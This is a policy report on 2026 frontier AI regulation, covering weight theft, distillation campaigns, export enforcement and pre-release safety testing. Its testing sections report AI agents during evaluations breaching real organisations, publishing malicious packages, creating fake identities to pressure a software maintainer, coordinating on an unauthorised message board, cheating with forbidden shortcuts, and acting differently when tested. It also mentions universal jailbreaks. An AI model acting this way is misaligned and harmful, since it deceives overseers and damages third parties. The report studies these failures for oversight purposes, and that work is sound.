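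Insiders can steal AI technology. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen and former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets for copying files about Google's AI chips and supercomputers while he worked there. But nationality is a poor predictor of who will steal, since an American employee with debts can copy the same files. The Commerce Department apparently did not regard foreign staff as the main danger, because it let them use Mythos again, in its letter of June 26, before it let the public use Fable.

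### Theft of the weights

A thief who copies a model's weights needs no account and can remove the safeguards. The standard analysis of this risk is *Securing AI Model Weights*, published in 2024 by RAND, a research organization that often works for the US government. It identified 38 ways to attack a developer and defined five levels of security. The first level stops amateurs, while the fifth would stop the most capable governments even if they made the theft a top priority. RAND thought the fifth level was not yet achievable and would take years of work and government help.

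The size of a model's weights file won't by itself prevent theft. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about two terabytes if each parameter needs two bytes. Anthropic describes criminals who used AI to help them steal more than a terabyte from a technology provider. In another case, attackers used one stolen developer credential to take full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. A frontier developer should have much better defenses than these victims, but AI is making attackers faster.

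One defense is to limit how quickly data can leave the computers that hold the weights. At 10 megabits per second, two terabytes would take more than 18 days to copy, which gives the security team time to notice. Anthropic announced limits of this kind in May 2025. It also acknowledged that the security standard it was adopting did not cover attacks by governments that specifically targeted the company. In November 2026 it postponed its next main training run partly to improve security, so it apparently still saw weaknesses.

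Chinese developers' use of thousands of fake accounts to access Claude is weak evidence that they don't have the weights of the leading American models. A company with a copy of Claude on its own servers would have little reason to run those accounts. But an intelligence service that stole the weights might use them for its own hacking and not share them.

Export law adds little protection against the theft of model weights. Theft is already a crime, and the export rules do not require a developer to guard weights that it stores domestically.

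### Copying through the answers

Distillation has become the best-documented way for a model's capabilities to leak. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June, it accused Alibaba of collecting 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks through more than 25,000 accounts, according to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*.

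The company's September report gives larger figures. The periods differ, so the table also shows a daily average, calculated from the totals.

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million | Nearly 5,000 in the first of two main pools |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 | 5,380 in one operation |
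| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 | Not given |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 | 273 in one operation |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 | Over 1,500 |

The American government makes a stronger claim in NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which names six companies and says the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns. It calls distillation the "core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. China's commerce ministry rejected the accusations as "groundless and legally unsound," according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026).

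The agencies were careless with dates. They list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But R1 came out in January 2025, and the two American models went on sale that August and September. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3. They also claim that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on "significant" data from Fable 5, which had been on sale for only about 18 days when K3 came out on July 16. That left Moonshot very little time, though it could have used the data in the last stage of training.

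The counts also don't measure how much ability the copiers gained. Zhipu used some of the exchanges to grade other models' answers and clean up its training data, which isn't copying in the strict sense. Anthropic also has an interest in the question, because it supports export controls on chips and argues that distillation explains why Chinese developers have advanced so quickly despite them. That may be true, but it lets supporters who take Chinese failure as proof that the controls work attribute any Chinese success to cheating instead of counting it as evidence against the controls.

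In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues tested what distillation can transfer by training small models on ChatGPT's answers. The small models picked up ChatGPT's confident style but closed little of the gap in factual accuracy.

DeepSeek got a much better result in its own 2025 paper on R1. A model with 32 billion parameters solved 47 percent of the problems in a mathematics competition when it learned to reason by trial and error, and 73 percent when DeepSeek instead trained it on about 800,000 examples produced mainly with R1. R1 itself solved 80 percent.

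The two results are compatible. Distillation seems to transfer a way of solving problems more easily than it transfers knowledge, and it works best on a student model that is already capable. The leading Chinese developers have such models, so the R1 result probably better indicates what they can gain. But R1's examples included its full reasoning, which American developers now mostly hide. That is why so many of the campaigns tried to make Claude reveal its reasoning.

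In October, Anthropic announced that new defenses around this reasoning had cut the data that distillers collect by roughly 90 to 99 percent. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) calls the evidence early, and nobody outside the company seems to have checked it. The burden on honest users looks small, since the company puts the false alarm rate below 0.1 percent, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* notes that the company also turned away significant revenue.

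Even a 99 percent cut might not be enough. Alibaba averaged 1.6 million exchanges a day, so after such a cut it could still collect 16,000 a day, or 800,000 in 50 days. With a 90 percent cut, it would need only five days to collect that many. This calculation is rough because exchanges vary a lot in value, but it suggests that only very good defenses would do more than delay a patient copier.

Copiers can also switch to other models. Anthropic watched Zhipu's staff try to copy Fable's hacking abilities, give up because of its safeguards, and turn to an older Claude model and another American developer's best model, which they thought had weaker safeguards. Zhipu then released GLM-5.3, which the Commerce Department's testing center called the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far, The Tribune reports. Other developers buy logs of other people's conversations with American models, a practice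 that *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) describes as hard to stop. The American developer can't block a request that a legitimate customer has already made.

### Models that no American rule can recall

A foreigner who can't get an American model can often use a Chinese one. According to The National Law Review, Chinese models processed about 61 percent of the tokens (word fragments) on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models, in mid-2026. People had downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models more than a billion times, and about 40 percent of new derivative models on the Hugging Face platform were built on Qwen.

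These figures are good evidence that many developers find Chinese models useful enough for real work, but they are easy to misread. OpenRouter's customers include Americans, and many of its customers go there to compare prices, which favors cheap models. Its figure also leaves out companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic and those that run a Chinese model on their own machines. Download figures count the same user many times.

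The National Law Review reports that Singapore moved its national model, SEA-LION, to a Qwen base, and that developers in the United Arab Emirates also built K2 Think on Qwen. Both countries can keep using their copies of Qwen whatever the US or Chinese government decides.

The EAR don't cover published weights, and these weights come from China in any case. Putting a Chinese developer on the Entity List would limit what Americans can sell it but wouldn't stop anyone from downloading its models. An export control on an American model therefore denies foreigners only the abilities that no open model has yet.

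### What the export agency can enforce

BIS would have to enforce a ban on foreign users, and it is a small agency. In fiscal 2024 it had roughly 500 employees and a budget of about $191 million. Congress raised the budget to about $235 million for 2026. The bureau's staff are responsible for every dual-use product that American companies export. In 2025 it had one export control officer for Southeast Asia, where investigators suspect smugglers of routing many advanced chips to China.

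The size of that trade is uncertain. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China during 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000.

Megaspeed, a data center company in Singapore, shows how slowly the government can act. Officials began investigating in 2024 whether it had helped Chinese buyers get restricted chips. In May 2025 the Commerce Department asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed, and a month later Nvidia put the company on its "no-sell" list, according to Business Standard's *Explained*. BIS did not add Megaspeed to the Entity List until November 23, 2026, about 17 months after Nvidia's decision.

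By then the case had become a scandal because The New York Times had reported that US intelligence officials believed a former Megaspeed executive was working for China. China has called the spying accusations groundless. The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that BIS had not added any company to the list since October 2025.

Nobody has proved that Megaspeed diverted chips. According to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026), BIS cited only a "significant risk" of diversion and did not claim that any had occurred. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Alibaba, whose Singapore unit BIS listed on the same day, also denies wrongdoing, according to Eastland and Diaz's *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe*. The case is therefore better evidence of how quickly the bureau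 acts than of how much smuggling occurs.

A staff shortage does not fully explain the delay. According to a Times report that Lau and colleagues summarize, Commerce agents had spent months on the case when Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and the department then handed the case to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure.

During this period, the government also made decisions that more inspectors would not have changed. By May 2026, the department had licensed nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, although none had shipped. In June, Reuters reported that the government had held off listing DeepSeek. Three months later, the government's own security agencies accused DeepSeek and other companies of distillation.

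Models should be easier to police than chips in one respect. Nvidia can't easily take back a chip that has reached a warehouse in Malaysia, but Anthropic can cut off an account in seconds, and its servers can log every request. BIS could concentrate on inspecting a few American providers instead of thousands of foreign buyers. BIS has done well against large American companies that keep good records. In 2023 it fined the disk-drive maker Seagate $300 million for selling to the Chinese company Huawei without a license. But BIS would need engineers who can read an AI company's logs, and AI companies can pay them far more.

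### Which leaks could a better rule close?

From the easiest to the hardest:

1. **Foreign employees.** A rule could close this leak almost completely, because developers know who their staff are. A better rule would let only a few people of any nationality copy the weights, which would also stop American thieves and cost much less talent.
2. **Theft of the weights.** The government could require a set level of security before a developer trains a dangerous model, and send inspectors to test it. The best-equipped governments might still get through. This is probably the most valuable rule available, because nobody can take back a stolen file.
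3. **Ordinary accounts.** For the most dangerous models, the government could limit access to organizations that identify their users. For mass-market models, it could make cloud companies and resellers identify their customers and share the names of those they ban. Determined foreigners would still get in through stolen accounts.
4. **Distillation.** A common minimum standard would stop copiers from simply moving to the American developer with the weakest defenses. It would make copying slower and more expensive, but it could not recall the conversations that are already for sale.
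5. **Foreign open-weight models.** Congress could forbid Americans to use them, but a company in Nairobi could still download them.

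## Can a regulator tell before release whether a model is safe enough?

Export officials can cut off a foreign customer without knowing exactly what a model can do, but a licensing regulator has to decide whether a model is safe enough before the public uses it. That decision is only as reliable as the tests it is based on. In 2026 testers became good at proving that models were dangerous but were much less able to prove them safe.

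### Capability, safeguards and conduct

Evaluators run capability tests to find out the most a model can do. Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, reports that developers often supply CAISI with models that have reduced or no safeguards for this purpose. A model that breaks into a test network clearly has the ability to do so, but a model may fail only because the evaluators gave it poor tools or too little computing time.

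In a safeguard test, evaluators leave the model's protections on and try to get around them, to measure how much work an attacker would have to do. A single bypass that works on everything proves that the safeguards are inadequate. If the testers find none in a week, other people, or the same testers with more time, might still find one.

In a conduct test, by contrast, evaluators give the model a harmless task, often a very hard one, and watch whether it breaks rules to finish. They measure how often it does, which can change a lot with the situation.

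How much each result matters depends on how the company plans to release the model. A company that keeps the model on its own servers can offset a dangerous ability with good safeguards. If it releases the weights openly, the capability test matters most, because anyone who downloads the model can remove its safeguards.

### What the 2026 tests found

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has published some of the most detailed results. Its report *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* begins with "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model must break into a system to find hidden text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73 percent of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

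AISI also used a "cyber range," a simulated network on which a model must carry out a whole attack. Its range "The Last Ones" has 32 steps and would take a person an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later finished the same range in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Digital Today.

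Ten attempts are too few to rank the two models. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, 3 successes in 10 are consistent with a true success rate of about 7 to 65 percent, and 2 in 10 with a rate of about 3 to 56 percent. But the results would be enough for a regulator that only wanted to know whether each model could do the task at all.

The test range had no defenders, and the test did not penalize models for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but AISI could not say whether the model could successfully attack a well-defended one.

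The Decoder reports that AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a bypass that worked on every malicious hacking request in the test. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking whether the final version worked. GPT-5.5 was on general sale by the time of the report.

OpenAI placed its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, above one of its own danger thresholds. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) defines a model as "Critical" for hacking if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them without human help. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attacks on such targets given only a general goal.

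Astra scored 100 percent on the ExploitBench test, but OpenAI worried that the test material had leaked into Astra's training data, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on the new test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two unreported flaws during the test. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary account.

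Irregular, a private testing company that worked with OpenAI, got a more mixed result. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but that neither model solved any in the "Elite" group. It is unclear how to weigh this result against OpenAI's threshold, which refers to "many" well-protected systems without giving a number. OpenAI chose the cautious reading, which obliged it to strengthen its safeguards before release. A company in more of a hurry could have read "many" the other way, so a licensing law should not leave that interpretation to the developer.

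OpenAI also reported that Astra refused 91.5 percent of the requests in its hacking jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a big improvement, but attackers can try again. If every attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, an attacker who tried ten times would have about a 59 percent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.915^10 ≈ 0.59). The true figure could be well above or below this, because real attempts are not independent and OpenAI runs separate filters in addition to the model's refusals.

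The conduct results are the hardest to interpret. OpenAI built "honeypot" tests that tempted a model to attack the security systems around it instead of solving its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its normal safeguards, attempted this in 56 percent of the tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra set off about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as GPT-5.6 Sol.

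On September 28, 25 days after Astra's release began, AISI reported nearly the opposite. In its simulations, Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that others rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models did. With OpenAI's hacking filters switched off, Astra did so in 29.2 percent of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 percent, according to The Next Web.

Both results can be correct, because the two tests put the model in different situations. But a regulator that saw only OpenAI's results would have concluded that Astra behaved better than its predecessor, while one that saw only AISI's would have concluded that it behaved worse. Anyone relying on conduct tests therefore needs results from several that were designed independently.

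In 2026, CAISI published assessments of Chinese open-weight models, which it evaluates after they are released. CAISI (2026) judged that GLM-5.2, released in June, was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, released the previous December. AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the hacking abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier.

CAISI also showed why a developer should not choose its own tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro looked about equal to the best American models on the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, but it lagged behind them on a set that CAISI had committed to in advance. DeepSeek wanted its model to look strong, whereas a developer applying for a license would want its model to look weak at dangerous tasks and could pick tests on which it did badly.

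If a regulator with the power to refuse had held these results, it could have defended the following decisions.

| Model | Defensible decision | What the tests left open |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Limit access to vetted organizations | Whether it could beat active defenders |
| GPT-5.5 | Hold the public release until AISI had retested the safeguards | Whether the updated safeguards worked |
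| GPT-6 Astra | Restrict its hacking abilities and order more conduct tests | How often it would break rules in ordinary work |
| GLM-5.2 | Allow it only if open weights at the level of GPT-5.2 were acceptable | What users could add after downloading it |

Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview without being ordered to, and OpenAI restricted Astra's most advanced hacking abilities. A license would most clearly have changed the outcome for GPT-5.5. The delay might have been short, since AISI had needed only six hours to break the earlier version.

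### Ways a good result can mislead

Tests become less useful as models improve. Once a model scores 100 percent, as Astra did on ExploitBench, the test can't measure how much better the next model is. AISI expects the same to happen to cyber ranges without defenders and plans to build harder ones. A regulator would have to replace its tests every few months while keeping old and new results comparable.

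The computing budget also affects the score. AISI stopped each range attempt at 100 million tokens, when Mythos Preview was still improving. AISI later showed that raising such limits changes both a model's measured ability and how fast the whole field appears to advance. A legal threshold would therefore have to state the budget, and a rich attacker could still spend more than the regulator did.

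Some abilities appear only after release, when customers modify the model, and safeguards can also fail after release. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, AISI found several weaknesses in Fable 5 that Anthropic listed at release, but two days later Amazon told the White House about another bypass. In February, AISI had also published an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

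Dean Ball, a former White House staffer, argues in his Hyperdimensional post that developers can improve safeguards quickly only with data from large-scale real use. This is a good argument against long reviews before release, but a weaker one against a staged release, in which a few thousand customers would supply some of that data before millions got access.

Models also cheat on tests. The Decoder reports that AISI found all five frontier models it checked sometimes used forbidden shortcuts in hacking exercises. The rates ranged from 7.8 percent of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent (67 of 475) for GPT-5.4. An evaluator who looks only at the final answer may wrongly count these runs as evidence of skill.

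Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told the Associated Press that if an AI agent books the right flight, for example, a simple test marks the task as correct even if the agent made a serious mistake on the way. He said there is still no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world.

Finally, a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test, a limit that OpenAI acknowledges in Astra's system card.

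### Harm during testing

Some of the worst incidents of 2026 happened during tests of AI models. In July, OpenAI agents working on a hacking evaluation called ExploitGym broke into Hugging Face's systems. METR, a nonprofit evaluator that investigated, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board. About 700 joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation was scored.

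Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that its models had breached three real organizations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. According to Anadolu Agency, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) describes further cases that two outside testing bodies reported on August 4.

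One of the two was AISI, which gave a full account in its *Incident Report* (2026). It had run a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. AISI counted 19 actions by agents against real people or organizations on the internet, spread over 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a public software project. It created several fake online identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm but admitted that in several cases only an alert human had prevented it. The agent also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

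AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' hacking filters. The software developer Simon Willison called the outcome "entirely unsurprising" under those conditions, but they explain only part of it. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the task look impossible within the rules. But agents also broke the rules in runs where they had what they needed to solve the task properly, and nobody had told them to deceive anyone.

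A check at release would not have prevented any of this. Weeks before AISI's case, the US government had cleared GPT-5.6 for broad release and lifted its controls on Mythos 5, but it had cleared versions with safeguards, and AISI was running versions without them. OpenAI likewise believes that the safeguards on its public products would have stopped the attack on Hugging Face.

Evaluators can't avoid this problem entirely, because they have to remove safeguards to learn what a model can do. A licensing law that required more testing would therefore create more chances for this kind of accident, unless it also set rules for the tests.

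The organizations involved have already begun adopting measures that such rules might contain. AISI now requires evaluators to justify internet access each time, and it is adding monitors that can block an agent during a run. In July, its security staff noticed the problem only on the fourth day, from unusual traffic, but then shut everything down within an hour. OpenAI introduced isolated test environments, tightened limits on network access, and paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements. It also stopped some frontier training for two weeks.

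These measures can fail too. *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (Lorica, 2026) notes that in September an internal OpenAI model exploited a network misconfiguration and gained limited internet access. Monitoring may also become harder, because OpenAI found Astra's written reasoning less useful for spotting misbehavior than its predecessor's. A regulator should require several independent barriers around a dangerous test and not count on the model to respect any of them.

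### Who could run the tests?

CAISI is the obvious American candidate. Its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), says it had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models. It can test in classified settings and draw on experts from other agencies. But developers work with it voluntarily, and nobody has to act on its findings. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the June shutdown and to have had little influence on the decision.

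The center also has little money. Congress gives it $10 million a year, and a loan brings this year's total to about $15 million. AISI has almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff. Representative Jay Obernolte thinks CAISI will eventually need about $100 million a year, though his bill provides $20 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

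Obernolte's larger figure, $100 million, looks about right for a licensing agency. If the agency reviewed 30 models a year, that would allow about $3.3 million for each, a little less than the FDA charges for one drug application. The current budget would allow $500,000 per model, even if CAISI spent none of it on its other work.

Money would not fix the center's political problems. In April, the White House removed one director after four days, and some officials thought the reason was his past work for Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*), and the center has had no permanent head since. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* describes the June order to stop publishing assessments as part of a struggle in which security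 officials wanted more control over testing. CAISI evidently did not stop publishing entirely, since its public assessment of GLM-5.2 contains data from mid-July.

Those security officials now lead the voluntary review. The NSA knows more about hacking than any civilian agency, but its director both sets the classified standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that this arrangement gives outside experts no way to catch mistakes. It proposes using federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors. These centers already have secure facilities and don't depend on AI developers for money. Several work mainly for the Defense Department, though, so they would be less independent of the Pentagon than of companies like OpenAI.

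AISI has the best public record of any government tester. Transformer notes that the system cards for GPT-5.6 and for Fable and Mythos list several weaknesses that AISI found and none that CAISI found. An American regulator could use AISI's evidence, but it could hardly let a foreign government decide what American companies may sell.

Private evaluators could add staff quickly, and Anthropic already gives METR's researchers access much like an employee's. But the Associated Press points out that the companies can limit that access or stop using an evaluator. Lorica compares paid private testers to the credit rating agencies, which gave top grades to bad mortgage securities while being paid by the banks that issued them. He would prefer something like Underwriters Laboratories, which has long used independent standards to test how products fail. A regulator could remove most of the conflict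 of interest by choosing the tester itself and billing the developer.

Even a well-funded testing body would be small compared with regulators in other industries. Carpenter and Ezell note that American government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022. The AI industry has far fewer companies to inspect, but its regulator would compete with those companies for every expert it hired.

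### How much proof does a gate need?

Licensing can be justified even if safety tests are imperfect, because a regulator doesn't need certainty to order a delay. A delay is worth its cost when p × L > C, where p is the reduction in the chance of a disaster, L is the damage the disaster would do, and C is the cost of waiting. If waiting a month cost $500 million and the disaster would do $50 billion in damage, the delay would have to cut the risk by more than one percentage point to be worthwhile.

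Those numbers are invented, and no regulator can measure such a risk to within a percentage point. But the formula shows why a well-founded suspicion can be enough to justify a delay when the possible damage is very large. It also shows the weak point in the case for pre-market licensing, because a delay that produces no useful information leaves p at zero, however large the disaster might be.

The regulator could instead divide the burden of proof according to what tests can establish. It would first have to show that a model has a specified dangerous ability, which capability tests are good at detecting. If serious testing within an agreed computing budget found no such ability, the model could go on sale. Some dangerous models would still be approved, as some dangerous drugs are.

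If the regulator did find the ability, the developer would have to show that its safeguards worked. The law could require the safeguards to withstand a skilled outside team for a fixed time, such as 200 hours, but it should not require proof that nobody can break them, because no developer can supply it. GPT-5.5 would have failed the 200-hour test at hour six. For conduct, the law could require the model to pass several tests that the developer had not designed, with enough runs to detect infrequent misbehavior. A model that misbehaves in none of 60 runs may still misbehave about 5 percent of the time.

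This standard is lower than the "substantial evidence" the FDA requires for a drug's benefits. Passing would mean that competent people had looked for specified dangers and either found none or failed to get past the protections. Approval should therefore be provisional, and the developer should have to report new ways around the protections and have the model retested when someone finds a serious one.

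## What do export controls and pre-market approval cost in innovation?

There is little direct evidence of how export controls or pre-market approval affect AI innovation, but economists have studied similar restrictions on encryption, satellites, chips, drugs and medical devices. Those rules reduced companies' foreign sales, delayed their products, or left them less sure what they could sell the next year. A company with less money or confidence has less reason to develop something new. Export controls mainly reduce sales, while approval mainly causes delay, and either can create uncertainty if officials run it badly.

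### Encryption in two strengths

In the early 1990s the United States classed strong encryption as a munition. From 1992, companies could easily export mass-market software only if its keys, the secret numbers that unlock messages, had 40 bits or fewer. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, few enough that in 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, found one in eight days using about 120 workstations and a few larger computers.

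Netscape, which made the leading web browser, therefore offered a version with 128-bit keys to Americans and one with 40-bit keys to everyone else. At the end of 1996, President Clinton moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's control list. Companies could then export 56-bit products if they promised to add a way for the government to recover keys. In January 2000, the government let companies export retail products of any strength to most of the world after a single technical review.

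CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, repeats the common view that the early controls "undermined US economic competitiveness" and achieved little. It says the controls were loosened in 1996, but companies got most of the relief in 2000.

Estimates of the damage differ widely. In 1996 the National Research Council thought American companies were losing at least a few hundred million dollars in sales a year. Two years later the Economic Strategy Institute, a think tank, predicted that the economy would lose $35 billion to $96 billion over five years. Neither could observe the sales that American companies would have made without the rules.

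The evidence on foreign competition is firmer. In 1999, researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, 167 of them with strong algorithms. The count shows that a German bank that couldn't buy a strong American product had alternatives. However, many of these products would have existed without American export controls, and the count doesn't measure sales.

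The weak versions also did harm long after the rules changed, because many websites kept supporting them. In 2015, researchers described an attack called FREAK that let someone intercepting a connection trick the browser and the website into using an old "export-grade" key. The attacker could then break the key with about $100 of rented computing. The next year, a related attack called DROWN threatened about a third of all websites that used encryption, including American ones.

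An AI developer might also make a weaker version for foreign users. This would be less likely to cause the same lasting problems, as long as the old model stayed on the developer's own servers.

Export controls lose more sales to rivals when foreign developers already offer comparable models. A customer in Singapore who loses access to an ordinary American model can switch to a good Chinese one. When Anthropic released Mythos, foreign customers had no equally good alternative, so a short control would probably have sent less business to rivals, though the losses would grow as those rivals caught up.

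### The satellite market after 1999

Congress moved commercial communications satellites onto the State Department's munitions list in March 1999, after investigators concluded that two American manufacturers had helped China improve its rockets while looking into failed launches. This put the satellites and their parts under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), so American companies needed permission even for many technical conversations with customers in allied countries.

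The European manufacturer Alcatel Space, later part of Thales Alenia Space, responded to the controls by advertising "ITAR-free" satellites, supposedly built without American parts, which customers could launch on cheap Chinese rockets.

American companies' average share of commercial communications satellites fell from 83 percent before 1999 to 50 percent afterward, Ryan Zelnio wrote in *The Space Review* in 2006. Industry figures based on manufacturing revenue show a smaller fall, from a little over 60 percent to a little over 40 percent.

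Sources disagree about how much of this loss the rules caused. The Aerospace Industries Association, which represents the manufacturers, estimated that they lost about $21 billion from 1999 to 2009, or roughly $1.9 billion a year. In a government survey published in 2007, companies attributed about $2.35 billion in lost foreign sales to the rules over four years, or roughly $590 million a year. The companies had an incentive to exaggerate, yet their annual figure was less than a third of the association's.

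The higher estimate makes sense only if American manufacturers would otherwise have kept roughly their old share, which seems unlikely. The telecommunications crash after 2000 cut orders, European governments supported their own manufacturers, and the dollar was strong at the start of the decade. The survey's figure is more believable, though it misses customers who never asked an American company for a price.

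Some European satellites advertised as "ITAR-free" also contained parts from Aeroflex, an American component maker that agreed in 2013 to an $8 million penalty for unlicensed exports. Thales Alenia blamed its suppliers for misinforming it and stopped offering ITAR-free satellites. By then Congress had voted to let the president relax the rules, and most commercial satellites returned to the Commerce list in November 2014.

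Like the satellite business, frontier AI has a few makers, enormous development costs and customers in allied countries. But a satellite operator uses each satellite for about 15 years, so a lost sale stays lost for a long time. A software company can switch AI models in an afternoon and switch back if the control ends, so AI developers would probably recover faster from a brief control than satellite makers did. A permanent control on all foreigners would hurt AI developers much more, because their customers would have time to rebuild their software around another supplier.

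### Chips and the companies that supply China

The best study of recent American controls is *Securing Technological Leadership?*, a Federal Reserve Bank of New York staff paper by Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024, revised 2025). They collected every addition of a Chinese organization to three BIS lists that restrict or complicate exports to named parties, then used customer and supplier data to identify American companies that had been selling to the listed organizations. The study measures the effect of these listings, not of the broad chip rules that BIS introduced in October 2022.

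To estimate that effect, the economists compared each affected supplier with other American exporters to China of similar size in the same industry, from three years before a listing to three years after. Tariffs hit both groups, so the comparison helps separate the effect of the listings from that of the 2018 and 2019 trade war.

| Outcome for affected American suppliers | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
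| Share price over the following 20 days | Down 2.5 percent relative to the market model |
| Revenue | Down 8.6 percent |
| Number of employees | Down 6.6 percent |
| Operating profit | Down by 25 percent of its average |
| Capital spending | No significant change |
| New customers at home or in allied countries | No significant increase |

The 156 suppliers lost an average of $857 million each in market value, which gives the paper's headline loss of about $130 billion. That average implies a typical market value of about $34 billion (857 million / 0.025), so a few very large companies probably account for much of the total. The figure also measures losses to shareholders, based on their guesses about future profits in the days after an announcement.

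The result on capital spending matters most for innovation. Crosignani and colleagues interpret it to mean that the controls did not greatly change the suppliers' long-term opportunities, and that companies adjusted by cutting staff. This is only mildly reassuring, because a company can protect its factories and still cut its research budget. Banks also lent less to the affected suppliers and charged them more.

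American companies did more than the law required. They ended 50 to 75 percent more relationships with Chinese customers that were not on the lists, apparently because they feared these customers would pass the goods on or soon be added to the lists. Anthropic's shutdown for all customers in June 2026 was an extreme case of the same caution.

The listed Chinese companies found new suppliers at home. Foreign companies that already sold to them earned more after the American controls, especially companies in allied countries. The Dutch company ASML sold its chipmaking machines to Chinese customers for years before the Netherlands restricted some of those sales. The controls therefore shifted some purchases from American suppliers to others instead of preventing them.

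Such losses are hard to forecast, as the 2022 chip rules showed. Lam Research, an American maker of chip-production equipment, said in October 2022 that the rules would cut its 2023 revenue by $2 billion to $2.5 billion. But by early 2024, China accounted for 42 percent of Lam's quarterly revenue, because Chinese companies were buying large amounts of equipment for making older kinds of chips, which the rules still allowed.

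Frontier developers have less to lose in China than Lam did. Anthropic already refuses to serve the country, so a control aimed only at China would cost it little direct revenue. A control that covered every foreigner would also take away customers in Europe, Japan and India. When the Biden administration published its AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, FedScoop reported a warning from Jason Oxman, who leads a technology trade group, that the rule's global limits threatened to "discourage the use of U.S. technology." Oxman was an interested party and the government never enforced the rule, but the satellite case makes his prediction plausible.

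### What a slower drug review costs

The best-known study of pre-market approval is economist Sam Peltzman's 1973 paper on the 1962 law that required drug makers to prove their drugs worked. Peltzman used the size of the drug market before 1962 to predict how many new drugs companies would have introduced without the law. He predicted about 40 a year from 1963 to 1970, but companies introduced about 16.

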